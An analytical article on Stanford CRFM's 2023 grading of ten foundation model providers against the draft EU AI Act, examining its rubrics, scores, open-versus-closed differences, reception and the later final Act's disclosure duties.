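# Stanford's 2023 grading of foundation model providers against the draft EU AI Act

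## What did the draft law ask for, and how did the Stanford team turn it into scores?

On 15 June 2023, four researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published grades for how well ten organisations that build large AI models met the European Union's draft AI Act. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) gave each organisation 0 to 4 points on each of twelve requirements in the draft, for a maximum of 48. Totals ranged from 5 to 36, as Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

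A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many uses. Examples include GPT-4, which OpenAI offers through ChatGPT, and BLOOM, which anyone can download. A model's provider is the organisation that builds it and makes it available.

### Parliament's draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed on its own version on 6 December 2022 and added a title on AI systems that can serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Parliament went further by adding separate duties for the providers of the underlying models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the biggest departure from the two earlier texts.

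The European Parliament gave its reasons for the new duties in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4, for example, has no control over how OpenAI developed the model. In the recitals in *Texts adopted* (2023), Parliament describes the result as a power imbalance and justifies the duties as a fair sharing of responsibility between model developers and those who build on their models.

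On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the vote set Parliament's position for the trilogues, the negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final law. The duties were not yet legally binding when the Stanford team published its grades a day later.

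Most of those duties were in Article 28b. Before putting a foundation model on the market, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It could use only datasets under suitable governance. It also had to ensure appropriate levels of performance and safety, save energy, write documentation for developers building on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. It then had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of generative models had three more duties: to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, to build in safeguards against unlawful output, and to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

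Section C of Annex VIII required the database entry to list the model's data sources, capabilities and limitations, risks and mitigations, training resources, performance, test results, and the member states where it was offered. The draft exempted many free and open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models. This gave the team a legal basis for grading free downloads and paid services on the same scale.

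### From 349 pages to twelve requirements

The team kept its working files in a public GitHub repository, stanford-crfm/EUAIActJune15. The repository's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, lists five steps: find the requirements, choose which to grade, write a scoring rule for each, pick the providers, and score them.

For the first step the researchers searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms and listed every duty directed at providers. They added the more general duties to which those passages referred, then read all 349 pages in order to catch whatever the search had missed. This gave 22 requirements. (One line of the methodology file has 20, evidently a slip, since the numbered list in the same file runs to 22.)

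They then dropped ten requirements. They thought five made little sense until the Act was in place: registration in the database, compliance before market entry, quality management, safeguards against unlawful content, and the "appropriate levels" of performance and safety. Two were trivial, the name of the provider and the name of the model. It was too early to assess the duty to keep documents for ten years, because foundation models had not existed for that long. The draft's general principles for all AI, such as human oversight, added nothing to the specific duties that implemented them. The duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI overlapped with the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated.

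The twelve remaining requirements fell into four groups: data (three), compute (two), the model itself (four) and deployment (three). An outsider could meaningfully assess each one from public documents.

### The rubrics

A rubric is the written rule for giving a provider 0 to 4 points on a requirement. The draft law contained no rubrics, so Bommasani and colleagues wrote them using their own expertise on the societal impact of foundation models. Parliament conceded in a recital that expertise in assessing these models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. Six months later, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on what Article 28b would cost a provider, still had no technical standards to work from.

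*Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, a file in the repository, marks six of the twelve requirements as additive, so a provider earned points for each item it disclosed, in any combination. For five others, the scorer rated the provider's published material on a scale from no disclosure to detailed disclosure. The rubric for machine-generated content combined the two methods.

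| Requirement | Group | How a provider earned points |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive** | | |
| Data sources | Data | 1 each: generic description; stages of training; sizes of the sources; fine-grained sourcing, such as named websites |
| Compute | Compute | 1 each: model size; training time with number and type of chips; training FLOPs (the count of arithmetic operations); context, such as the compute supplier |
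| Energy | Compute | 1 each: energy use; emissions; how the provider measured them; steps to reduce them |
| Risks and mitigations | Model | 1 each: list of risks; list of mitigations; how far the mitigations work; why the remaining risks resist mitigation |
| Evaluations | Model | 1 each: accuracy on several benchmarks; unintentional harms, such as bias; intentional harms, such as misuse; other factors, such as robustness |
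| Testing | Model | 1–2 for process and results of internal tests; 1 for outside evaluations; 1 for outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| **Graded** | | |
| Data governance | Data | 0 silence; 1 vague mention; 2–3 specific protocols on suitability or bias; 4 an explicit rule that data must pass governance measures |
| Copyrighted data | Data | 0 silence; 1 vague acknowledgement; 2–3 discussion of specific copyrighted material; 4 detailed separation of copyrighted from other data |
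| Capabilities and limitations | Model | 0 silence; 1 vague; 2–3 specific; 4 detailed, with evaluations or examples |
| Member states | Deployment | 0 silence on the EU; 2 permitted or prohibited states; 4 practice in each state, with any differences |
| Downstream documentation | Deployment | 0 silence; 1 generic acknowledgement; 2 documents exist, route to developers unclear; 3–4 a fairly clear or clear route |
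| **Mixed** | | |
| Machine-generated content | Deployment | 1–3 for disclosure within the provider's own service; 1 more for a mechanism that works beyond it, such as a watermark |

The compute rubric draws on Section C, which required a description of training resources, including computing power and training time. GPT-4, for example, loses the first three points on this rubric because OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety.

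The report gives some compute figures, but only relative to GPT-4's own compute, so readers can't convert them into a count of operations. For example, it says OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report supports a grade of 0 out of 4, or at most 1, because only the point for context is arguable. This grade reflects what OpenAI didn't disclose, so a model trained with ten times as much compute and described in the same way would receive the same grade.

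### Ten providers, two scorers

The ten providers were AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, EleutherAI, Google, Hugging Face with BigScience, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stanford CRFM describes them as "major" providers and gives no further criterion. It graded each provider on one flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI, PaLM 2 for Google, Claude for Anthropic and LLaMA for Meta. Each grade therefore reflects the public documentation of a single model, and a company with several models may document some better than others.

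Hugging Face is an awkward case because it is best known for hosting models that other people upload. The team graded it on BLOOM, a large language model built by BigScience, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated. EleutherAI, a research group that was also one of the ten providers graded, later described BLOOM as the project's real flagship, developed to put transparency in AI into practice. That makes BLOOM the natural choice, but the scale largely measured disclosure, which BLOOM's makers had made a goal. Its score therefore can't be assumed to hold for everything else on Hugging Face's site.

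The study's two lead authors scored all ten providers on all twelve requirements, each working independently, which makes 120 grades apiece. Their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two scorers gave the same grade, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each scorer used each grade. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are called "substantial" agreement, which is also the term used in the study.

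Bommasani and colleagues don't report how often the two scorers gave identical grades, but this can be roughly estimated. If both scorers had used the five grades equally often, $p_e$ would be 0.2, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean they agreed in about 79% of cases, or 95 out of 120, and disagreed in about 25. All the authors then met as a panel and merged the two sets of scores by discussion.

This is decent evidence that the rubrics were clear to the scorers, but the scorers belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics, and outsiders might have agreed less. Agreement between scorers also doesn't show that the rubrics represent the law correctly.

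### Do the scores measure compliance?

For most of the twelve requirements, the rubrics come reasonably close to the draft law. Seven of the requirements matched entries in Section C, which providers would have had to file in a public database, and an eighth, the copyright summary, was also a duty to publish. Searching public documents is a sensible way to test whether providers met such duties. The fit is still loose in places. The team traced risks, evaluations and testing to Article 28b as well as Section C. Article 28b required providers to reduce risks and test their models, and to report that they had, but the rubrics covered the reporting.

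The energy score matches the draft law least closely. Article 28b required providers to design and develop their models so as to reduce energy use and waste, making use of applicable standards. The four points, however, were for publishing energy use, emissions, how they were measured and efforts to cut them. A wasteful company that disclosed all of this could therefore outscore an efficient one that published nothing, by 4 to 0. The draft also suspended the duty to save energy until the relevant European standards appeared, so no provider could yet have breached that duty even if Parliament's draft had become law immediately.

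Another sentence in the same provision comes closer to the rubric. It required models to be built so that people can measure and log the models' consumption, but this is also a design duty. Neither Article 28b nor Section C expressly called for published emissions figures, although Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the draft required a description of the emissions from training.

The shift is similar but smaller for data governance. The draft law required providers to "process and incorporate only datasets" under appropriate governance, with checks on the suitability of sources and on possible biases. The highest level of the rubric, an explicit rule that data must pass governance measures, resembles that duty. But the scorers could see only whether a provider had published such a rule, not whether it followed the rule or followed one it had never published.

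Under some rubrics, a provider had to do more than the draft law required to earn full marks. Section C required a provider to name the member states where its model was available. The rubric gave 2 points for such a list and the full 4 only for an account of practice in each state, so a provider could fully comply and receive half marks. None of the twelve rubrics set a score at which a provider counted as compliant. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless converted points into percentages and described a total of 42 out of 48 as almost 90% compliance, though a provider with that total might have met all twelve requirements or failed several.

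A related problem is that the total gave every requirement the same weight, so a full account of availability by member state earned as many points as a full account of risks and mitigations. Few people who worry about foundation models would consider the two equally important. Any other weights would also have needed a defence, and readers can at least see equal weights and undo them. But under any weighting, points for excellent benchmark reporting can offset those lost for a missing copyright summary, whereas meeting one legal duty doesn't excuse a provider from another.

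The requirements the team left out include the duty to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" and the duty to build in safeguards against unlawful content. (Corrigibility means, roughly, that people can correct a system when it goes wrong.) These two duties were the core safety requirements of Article 28b. Without them in the grading, a provider could in principle have scored 48 with a model that was easy to hijack and produced illegal material on request, provided it documented all this well. The team had a fair reason to leave them out, since in June 2023 there was no agreed measure of how much corrigibility is appropriate, and a grade invented for the purpose would have been of little use.

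The reliance on public information matters more for some requirements than for others. Where providers had a duty to publish something, not publishing it was a failure to comply. But Article 28b required them to write downstream documentation for the developers who build on their models, and a company could share this under contract without posting it online, so its score could be too low. Scores could also be too high, because the rubrics gave credit for describing a safeguard and included no step for checking that it existed. The team invited providers to respond to their scores.

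The authors anticipated several of these objections. They wrote that their reading of the draft was "not genuine statutory interpretation", though it might inform such interpretation where the law was unclear. Stanford CRFM adds that nothing in the analysis is legally binding, and that much of it would probably differ from the legal position once the Act took effect. In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that their twelve requirements leave out a few of the most substantive ones, and argue that the scores therefore understate how hard it would be to comply with all 22.

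The Stanford team is very likely right about the difficulty, since securing a model against attack is harder than listing its data sources. In the same footnote, the team warns that low scorers would have even more work to do on the full set of requirements. They would certainly have had more duties to meet, but so would the high scorers. The grades don't show how far along any provider was, because a company can spend heavily on testing and security and publish almost nothing about either.

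## What did the scores show, and how did open and closed releases differ?

No provider came close to full marks. The ten averaged about 20 points out of 48, and only Hugging Face, with BLOOM, reached three quarters of the maximum. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each earned less than a quarter. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reprints the complete grid of 120 scores, as do Aryan, Nain and colleagues (2023), in *The Costly Dilemma*. Adding up the grid gives these totals:

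| Flagship model | Provider | Release | Data and compute (of 20) | Model (of 16) | Deployment (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face/BigScience | Open | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 19 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 5 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 3 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | Closed | 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
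| Stable Diffusion v2 | Stability AI | Open | 13 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | Closed | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A release is open if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for download, and closed if they are kept private. Bommasani and colleagues treat release as a spectrum, but for simplicity they count GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and LLaMA as broadly open and PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude as restricted or closed. By the same test, Stable Diffusion v2 was open and the other three models were closed. LLaMA is borderline because Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied.

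Five models scored between 21 and 27. The order of those five means little, since the two scorers had probably disagreed on about a fifth of the grades before the panel merged them. The 13-point gap between LLaMA and Jurassic-2 is much too wide for such disagreement to explain. Low-scoring models still attracted customers. Aleph Alpha had already secured a place for Luminous in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise language model service, according to Techzine's *Research*.

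### Where most providers fell short

Bommasani and colleagues identify four areas in which many providers scored 0 or 1: copyrighted data, compute and energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. The grid of scores supports this and shows one more such area.

| Requirement | Points earned by all ten (of 40) | Providers scoring 0 or 1 | Open average (of 4) | Closed average (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
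| Copyrighted data | 7 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Member states | 9 | 7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Testing | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Evaluations | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy | 16 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Risks and mitigations | 16 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Compute | 17 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Data governance | 19 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Machine-generated content | 21 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Data sources | 22 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Downstream documentation | 24 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
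| Capabilities and limitations | 27 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Eight providers scored 0 on copyrighted data, meaning they published nothing about the copyright status of their training data. Only EleutherAI (4) and BigScience (3) published any such information. Bommasani and colleagues connect this lack of disclosure to unsettled law. Much of the material that developers collect from the internet is probably under copyright, and it was unclear whether training on it counted as fair use, so listing it might have helped someone sue the provider.

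On compute, all four open models scored 4, five closed models scored 0, and Luminous scored 1. The providers that scored 0 had not disclosed even the size of their models. Energy scores split in nearly the same way. Researchers disagreed about how to measure the energy used in training, but they had built several tools for reporting it, so measurement difficulty can't fully explain five scores of 0.

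Many providers listed risks, but few described what they had done to mitigate them, and fewer still said how well those measures had worked. Kevin Klyman, one of the study's two lead authors, told Axios that this was the most concerning finding, because "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are." None of the ten explained why its remaining risks could not be mitigated, so none earned the fourth point. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 scored 3 each, so they must have earned the point for reporting how well their mitigations worked.

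Providers' evaluations usually fell short in measuring deliberate misuse, robustness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Only GPT-4 earned all 4 points for evaluations. Scores for testing were lower, with GPT-4 highest at 3 and five providers at 0. Some of these low scores may reflect immature methods more than secrecy. Stable Diffusion v2, the only image generator in the group, scored 0 on both requirements, and Bommasani and colleagues note that standards were least developed for models other than language models. They saw the US CHIPS Act, which instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create AI testbeds, as one way to improve standards.

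Greenberg, in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*, also noticed that companies struggled across the board with the member states requirement. It had the second-lowest score of all twelve requirements but isn't among the study's four areas. Six providers said nothing about where in the EU they offered their models. This doesn't seem like a serious failing, since no law yet required the disclosure and a list of countries could have earned a provider 2 points.

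### Open and closed releases

In Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023), Daniel Zhang, another of the study's authors, described a "clear divide" between open and closed models. Open models did better on disclosing the resources used to build them, while closed models did better on deployment. EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and compute but only 10 of the other 28. Google earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment and 16 of the other 36.

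Bommasani and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference in resource disclosure. Organisations that release models openly often value transparency in general, so they also describe their data and hardware. Closed models tend to power a company's main products, and the company may see the make-up of its data as a competitive advantage, or copyrighted material in it as a liability. They attribute the difference in deployment to control, since a provider that runs its model behind its own interface can monitor and restrict its use, whereas one that has released the weights largely can't.

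The evidence that open and closed releases differed in disclosure about data and compute is strong, even with ten models. The lowest open score was 13 and the highest closed score was 7. There are $\binom{10}{4} = 210$ ways to pick four models out of ten, so if release type were unrelated to disclosure, the four open models would take the top four places about once in 210 times.

But openness alone may not explain the difference. Meta and Stability AI released open models and still scored 0 on copyrighted data, like every closed provider. The two open providers that scored well were research projects without a flagship product to protect. A comparison of four providers is thin evidence, but it suggests that a provider's aims and legal exposure mattered as well as whether it released the weights.

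The pattern is much weaker for deployment. Closed models averaged 6 points out of 12 and open models 4.5, and without PaLM 2 the closed average falls to 5. In the 24 possible pairings of a closed model with an open one, the closed model scored higher in 14, lower in 7 and the same in 3, which isn't far from what chance would give.

Closed providers led on two of the three deployment requirements. They were well ahead on labelling machine-generated content, which fits the explanation about control, because a provider can more easily label output that passes through its own service. They also led on disclosing the EU member states where they offer their models, though an open project can list those without controlling its users. Open providers led on the third requirement, documentation for downstream developers.

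Press accounts sometimes made closed models sound safer than the grades could show. DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act* (2023) described proprietary models as heavily tested, with robust risk mitigation. That fairly summarizes what OpenAI had published about GPT-4, but not what the makers of Claude, Jurassic-2 and Luminous had published, for which they scored 0, 1 and 0 on testing.

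Open models averaged 27 points and closed models about 16, but this lead depends heavily on which requirements the team graded. Five of the twelve requirements concerned data and compute. Without those five, closed models lead with an average of 13.2 of the remaining 28 points, compared with 10.8 for open models. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 would then tie for first place with 22, ahead of BLOOM with 17, and GPT-NeoX would drop to fifth with 10.

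Grading the omitted duties, such as safeguards against unlawful output, might have shifted the result further in favor of companies that host their own models. These companies can add filters and fix faults for every user at once, while an open project can't make people replace the copies they downloaded.

Article 28b also covered open-source models, so open projects could not dismiss their weak deployment scores as irrelevant. Bommasani and colleagues advised the EU to consider stronger deployment duties for anyone who brings a foundation model to market, though the final Act instead exempted many open models from some duties. Their advice makes sense for documentation, which a provider can finish before release. It is harder to apply to monitoring because, as they note themselves, open projects have little control over their users. A stricter duty wouldn't give these projects more control,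 and it might lead them to stop releasing weights.

### Was 42 out of 48 within reach?

Bommasani and colleagues argued that providers could already comply with the twelve requirements. They added up the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42. They thought that many providers could reach the high 30s or the 40s through "meaningful, but plausible, changes", and that enforcing the requirements would therefore improve providers' conduct without requiring anything infeasible.

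The combination joins an open release, BLOOM, with a closed one, GPT-4. To match it, BLOOM needed only 6 more points: one each for capabilities, risks, evaluations and testing, and two for member states. BigScience could have published all of that without changing how it released the model, although the evaluations and tests would have cost money. GPT-4 needed 17 more points, 16 of them for information about data and compute that OpenAI had declined to publish. OpenAI could have disclosed the model's size and training hardware, since it knew both.

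The study's advice to providers is to copy the best of their similar peers, so a stricter test combines only providers with the same release strategy. The best scores on each requirement add up to 38 among the four open models, but to 33 among the six closed ones, short of the high 30s. No closed provider scored above 1 on copyright, compute or energy, so to exceed 33 there, one would have had to disclose something none of its closed competitors did.

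Bommasani and colleagues believed that sufficient disclosure about data and compute would be commercially feasible if providers acted together, through industry standards or under regulation. This is a good answer to concerns about competition. A company that publishes its methods alone helps its rivals and learns nothing in return, but it doesn't fall behind if its rivals have to publish too. The answer is weaker on copyright, because a list of protected works exposes a company to lawsuits whether or not its rivals publish theirs.

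In its response to Parliament's text, EleutherAI said it could not fully comply with the energy requirements because, like most groups that train large models, it didn't own the chips, and its cloud providers treated some of the data as proprietary. Yet GPT-NeoX had scored 4 out of 4 on energy. Full marks on the rubric evidently required less than EleutherAI thought the law did, so the 42 points are weaker evidence that providers could comply with the draft itself.

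EleutherAI also worried about how many models it would have to document and test. Its Pythia project had released models in eight sizes, with 154 snapshots of each from different stages of training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Counting all the variations, EleutherAI expected the draft to require separate documentation and testing for more than 5,000 models. The Stanford team thought that disclosure in many cases took minimal work compared with building a foundation model. That is plausible for a single flagship model, but it doesn't hold for a research group with thousands of snapshots unless regulators let the group document them together.

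### Less disclosure, and what the authors advised

Bommasani and colleagues also thought that major releases were becoming less transparent, because the then-recent technical reports on GPT-4 and PaLM 2 openly left out much about data and compute. OpenAI had disclosed more in 2020, when it published the size of GPT-3 and the mix of data behind it. Still, two reports are limited evidence of a trend, and the study graded each provider only once, so its scores can't show change over time. The two companies also hadn't become secretive about everything. GPT-4 earned 3 of the 20 points for data and compute and PaLM 2 earned 5, but they had the two highest scores on the four requirements about the model itself.

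The Stanford researchers' main advice to governments everywhere was to put transparency first. They cited social media, where they believed a lack of transparency had led to many of the harms. Their grades can't show that transparency matters more than, say, mandatory safety testing, but the argument that outsiders need information before they can hold a company to account doesn't depend on the grades. The researchers also asked legislators, regulators and courts to settle how copyright applies to training and to what models produce.

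The draft EU law called for a "description of the model's performance", and the Stanford researchers wanted the law or its technical standards to specify which aspects this covered, suggesting accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. They also wanted enforcement agencies to have enough technical staff. They proposed that providers disclose how people use a model, for example for medical advice or legal documents, a duty Parliament had not included. To spare smaller companies, this duty could apply only to the most influential providers, just as the EU's Digital Services Act reserves some duties for very large online platforms. It would suit companies that run their own service much better than open projects, because those companies can see how customers use their models and open projects mostly can't.

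The Stanford researchers said providers should work with academia and civil society towards common standards, and in the meantime copy whichever similar provider did best. They named documentation for downstream developers as an easy place to start. Cohere scored 4 on documentation, while Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored 0, though all four had closed models.

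## How was the study received, and what became of the obligations it graded?

A week after publication, Axios described the results more harshly than the study had. Its headline said that AI models "flunk" the draft rules, and it called leading models "woefully non-compliant with responsible AI standards". The study had no pass mark, though, and the draft law didn't yet bind anyone. Tech Brew also reported that most flagship models didn't comply, but it included a caution from co-author Daniel Zhang that the grades reflected one interpretation of a draft that lacked specifics on enforcement and measurement.

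Axios wrote that closed models scored higher on risk mitigation, whereas the study had found their advantage in deployment. In the study's scores, closed models did have a small lead on risks and mitigations, averaging 1.8 points to 1.3 for open models, but only because of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The other four closed models averaged 1.25, the same as the four open ones.

Axios added that the study would feature in a hearing of the US House Science Committee that day, 22 June 2023. The official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the chairman, Frank Lucas, cited a different Stanford study in his opening statement, one that ranked universities by how many AI papers they published. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, didn't mention the grading in her opening statement either. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging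 Face, the top-scoring provider, was one of the witnesses. The Axios preview alone is poor evidence that the grades influenced Congress.

On 5 July 2023 Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's lead authors, presented the findings on a panel with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through the European Parliament. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the discussion, *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023), Bommasani criticized the draft for ignoring how people use a model and how developers build their datasets, and for giving outside researchers no access to models. Tudorache promised to take up the issue of researcher access immediately.

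Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, wanted lawmakers to define what transparency legally required. She also said there were no great ways to evaluate "even one aspect of bias" robustly, which is a reason to interpret the low evaluation scores cautiously. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was more concerned with which agencies would enforce the law and thought negotiators had to settle that first.

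### The authors' compromise proposal

By December 2023 the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. Parliament wanted binding requirements. The Commission and Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, favoured two tiers, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. Mistral AI, a French developer, complained loudly about the compliance burden, but an alliance of small and medium-sized European firms supported requirements for model providers.

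Stanford CRFM responded with a detailed proposal for a deal, which it described as potential common ground rather than ideal regulation. In the lower of its two tiers, commercial providers and other well-resourced developers would register their models and publish a transparency report, whose required contents came mostly from Parliament's draft. For models in the higher tier, those with a demonstrated impact on society, providers would also have to secure the models, try to break them and report the results, give independent auditors access, and report harms to a government platform. Possible measures of impact included the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, and users. The AI Office, the Commission body that now enforces the rules for these models, would set the threshold for the higher tier.

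The proposal softened some of the duties that the team had graded in June. A provider that couldn't get energy figures from its cloud company could instead name the operator and location of the hardware, which would have largely met EleutherAI's objection. Parliament had wanted providers to explain why remaining risks "cannot be mitigated", and none of the ten had earned the point for doing so. Under the new wording, they would only have to explain why such risks "are not mitigated". Providers had scored lowest on summarizing copyrighted training data, a requirement the proposal replaced with a general summary of the data.

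Stanford CRFM estimated what the transparency report would cost a provider beyond its existing work, and put 13 of the 16 items at "minimal cost". The exceptions were data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations. These estimates are plausible for facts that a company already records, such as the size of its model. But they leave out the cost of lawyers, and providers probably kept quiet about their data mainly because of legal exposure, so the estimates are least informative for data disclosures, which companies resisted most.

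Bommasani, Hau and colleagues write in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that they "extensively engaged" with EU legislators in the months after the grading. The final Act resembles their proposal in having two tiers and requiring a general summary of training data, but this is weak evidence of influence because the Commission and Spain already supported tiers.

The Act mostly did not adopt the researchers' more distinctive proposals. Its default test for the higher tier is computing power, with user numbers only as an alternative. It has no provision for access by independent auditors, despite Tudorache's promise, or for people outside the companies to report harms. Bommasani later helped write the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, published in July 2025.

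### From Parliament's draft to the final Act

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Bommasani and colleagues coded the requirements in both texts by what a provider had to do and who received the information. The main changes were these:

| | Parliament's draft (June 2023) | Final Act (2024) |
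|---|---|---|
| Tiers | The same duties for all providers | Further duties for models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations |
| Public disclosure | Emphasis on disclosure to the public | One public duty specific to these models, a summary of training data |
| Open models | No exemption | Exempt from many duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide annual turnover or €10 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

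The final Act changed who receives providers' information more than the types of information they must disclose. Most of it now goes to public authorities or to companies that build on the model. Rivals don't see it, which removes much of the commercial objection to disclosure and may make providers franker with regulators. But outsiders can no longer check whether providers have met most of their duties, so a repeat of the 2023 grading against the final Act could assess few of them from public documents alone.

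In August 2024 the Stanford researchers counted 25 requirements in the Act. A later version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, lists 31, and 27 of them (87%) are disclosures. The researchers probably divided the same provisions more finely, since both versions list only one duty to inform the public.

The $10^{25}$ threshold leaves most models in the lower tier. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that met it, using estimates from the research group Epoch. Of the ten flagship models from 2023, only GPT-4 was on the list. Providers in the higher tier must evaluate their models, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Providers in the lower tier have only one duty beyond disclosure, which is to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

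*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that open models without systemic risk need only that copyright policy and the public training summary. To qualify, a provider must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture. Meta's first release of LLaMA would not have qualified, because only approved researchers could get the weights. The requirement to label machine-generated content, also graded in 2023, is now in a separate article on AI systems. Since August 2026, new systems that generate content have had to mark it in machine-readable form.

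### The public training summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

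The AI Office published the template for these summaries nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model, the second covers data sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data), and the third covers how the provider respects opt-outs from data mining and removes illegal content.

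Few companies filled it in at first. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the quality assessment's three authors work.

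This timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty, which had already applied for a year. It also fits the Stanford team's 2023 prediction that enforcement would change what providers disclosed.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary judgement, still needed one. Both numbers had doubled since August. Google accounted for 14 of the 46 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Anthropic for six. Some of these gaps may reflect disagreements about scope, because Google writes one summary for a whole family of models. Similarly, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, it might not need its own summary, though the lab prefers to treat them as separate models.

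The lab gives each summary two grades. Transparency measures how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* divides the assessment into 242 questions and gives each a weight from 1 to 25. The percentage for each grade is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i m_i}$$

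where $s_i$ is the summary's score on question $i$, $m_i$ is the highest possible score and $w_i$ is the weight. If there were only two equally scored questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that satisfied only the first would get 96%, and one that satisfied only the second would get 4%. An A+ takes at least 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

Seven of the ten providers from 2023 have at least one graded summary. Here they are in the order of their 2023 scores:

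| Provider | Summaries graded by December 2026 | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Six, including GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Cohere | Command A+ | C | C |
| Meta | Three, including Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | Eight, including Claude Opus 5 | C (seven), C+ (one) | D+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |

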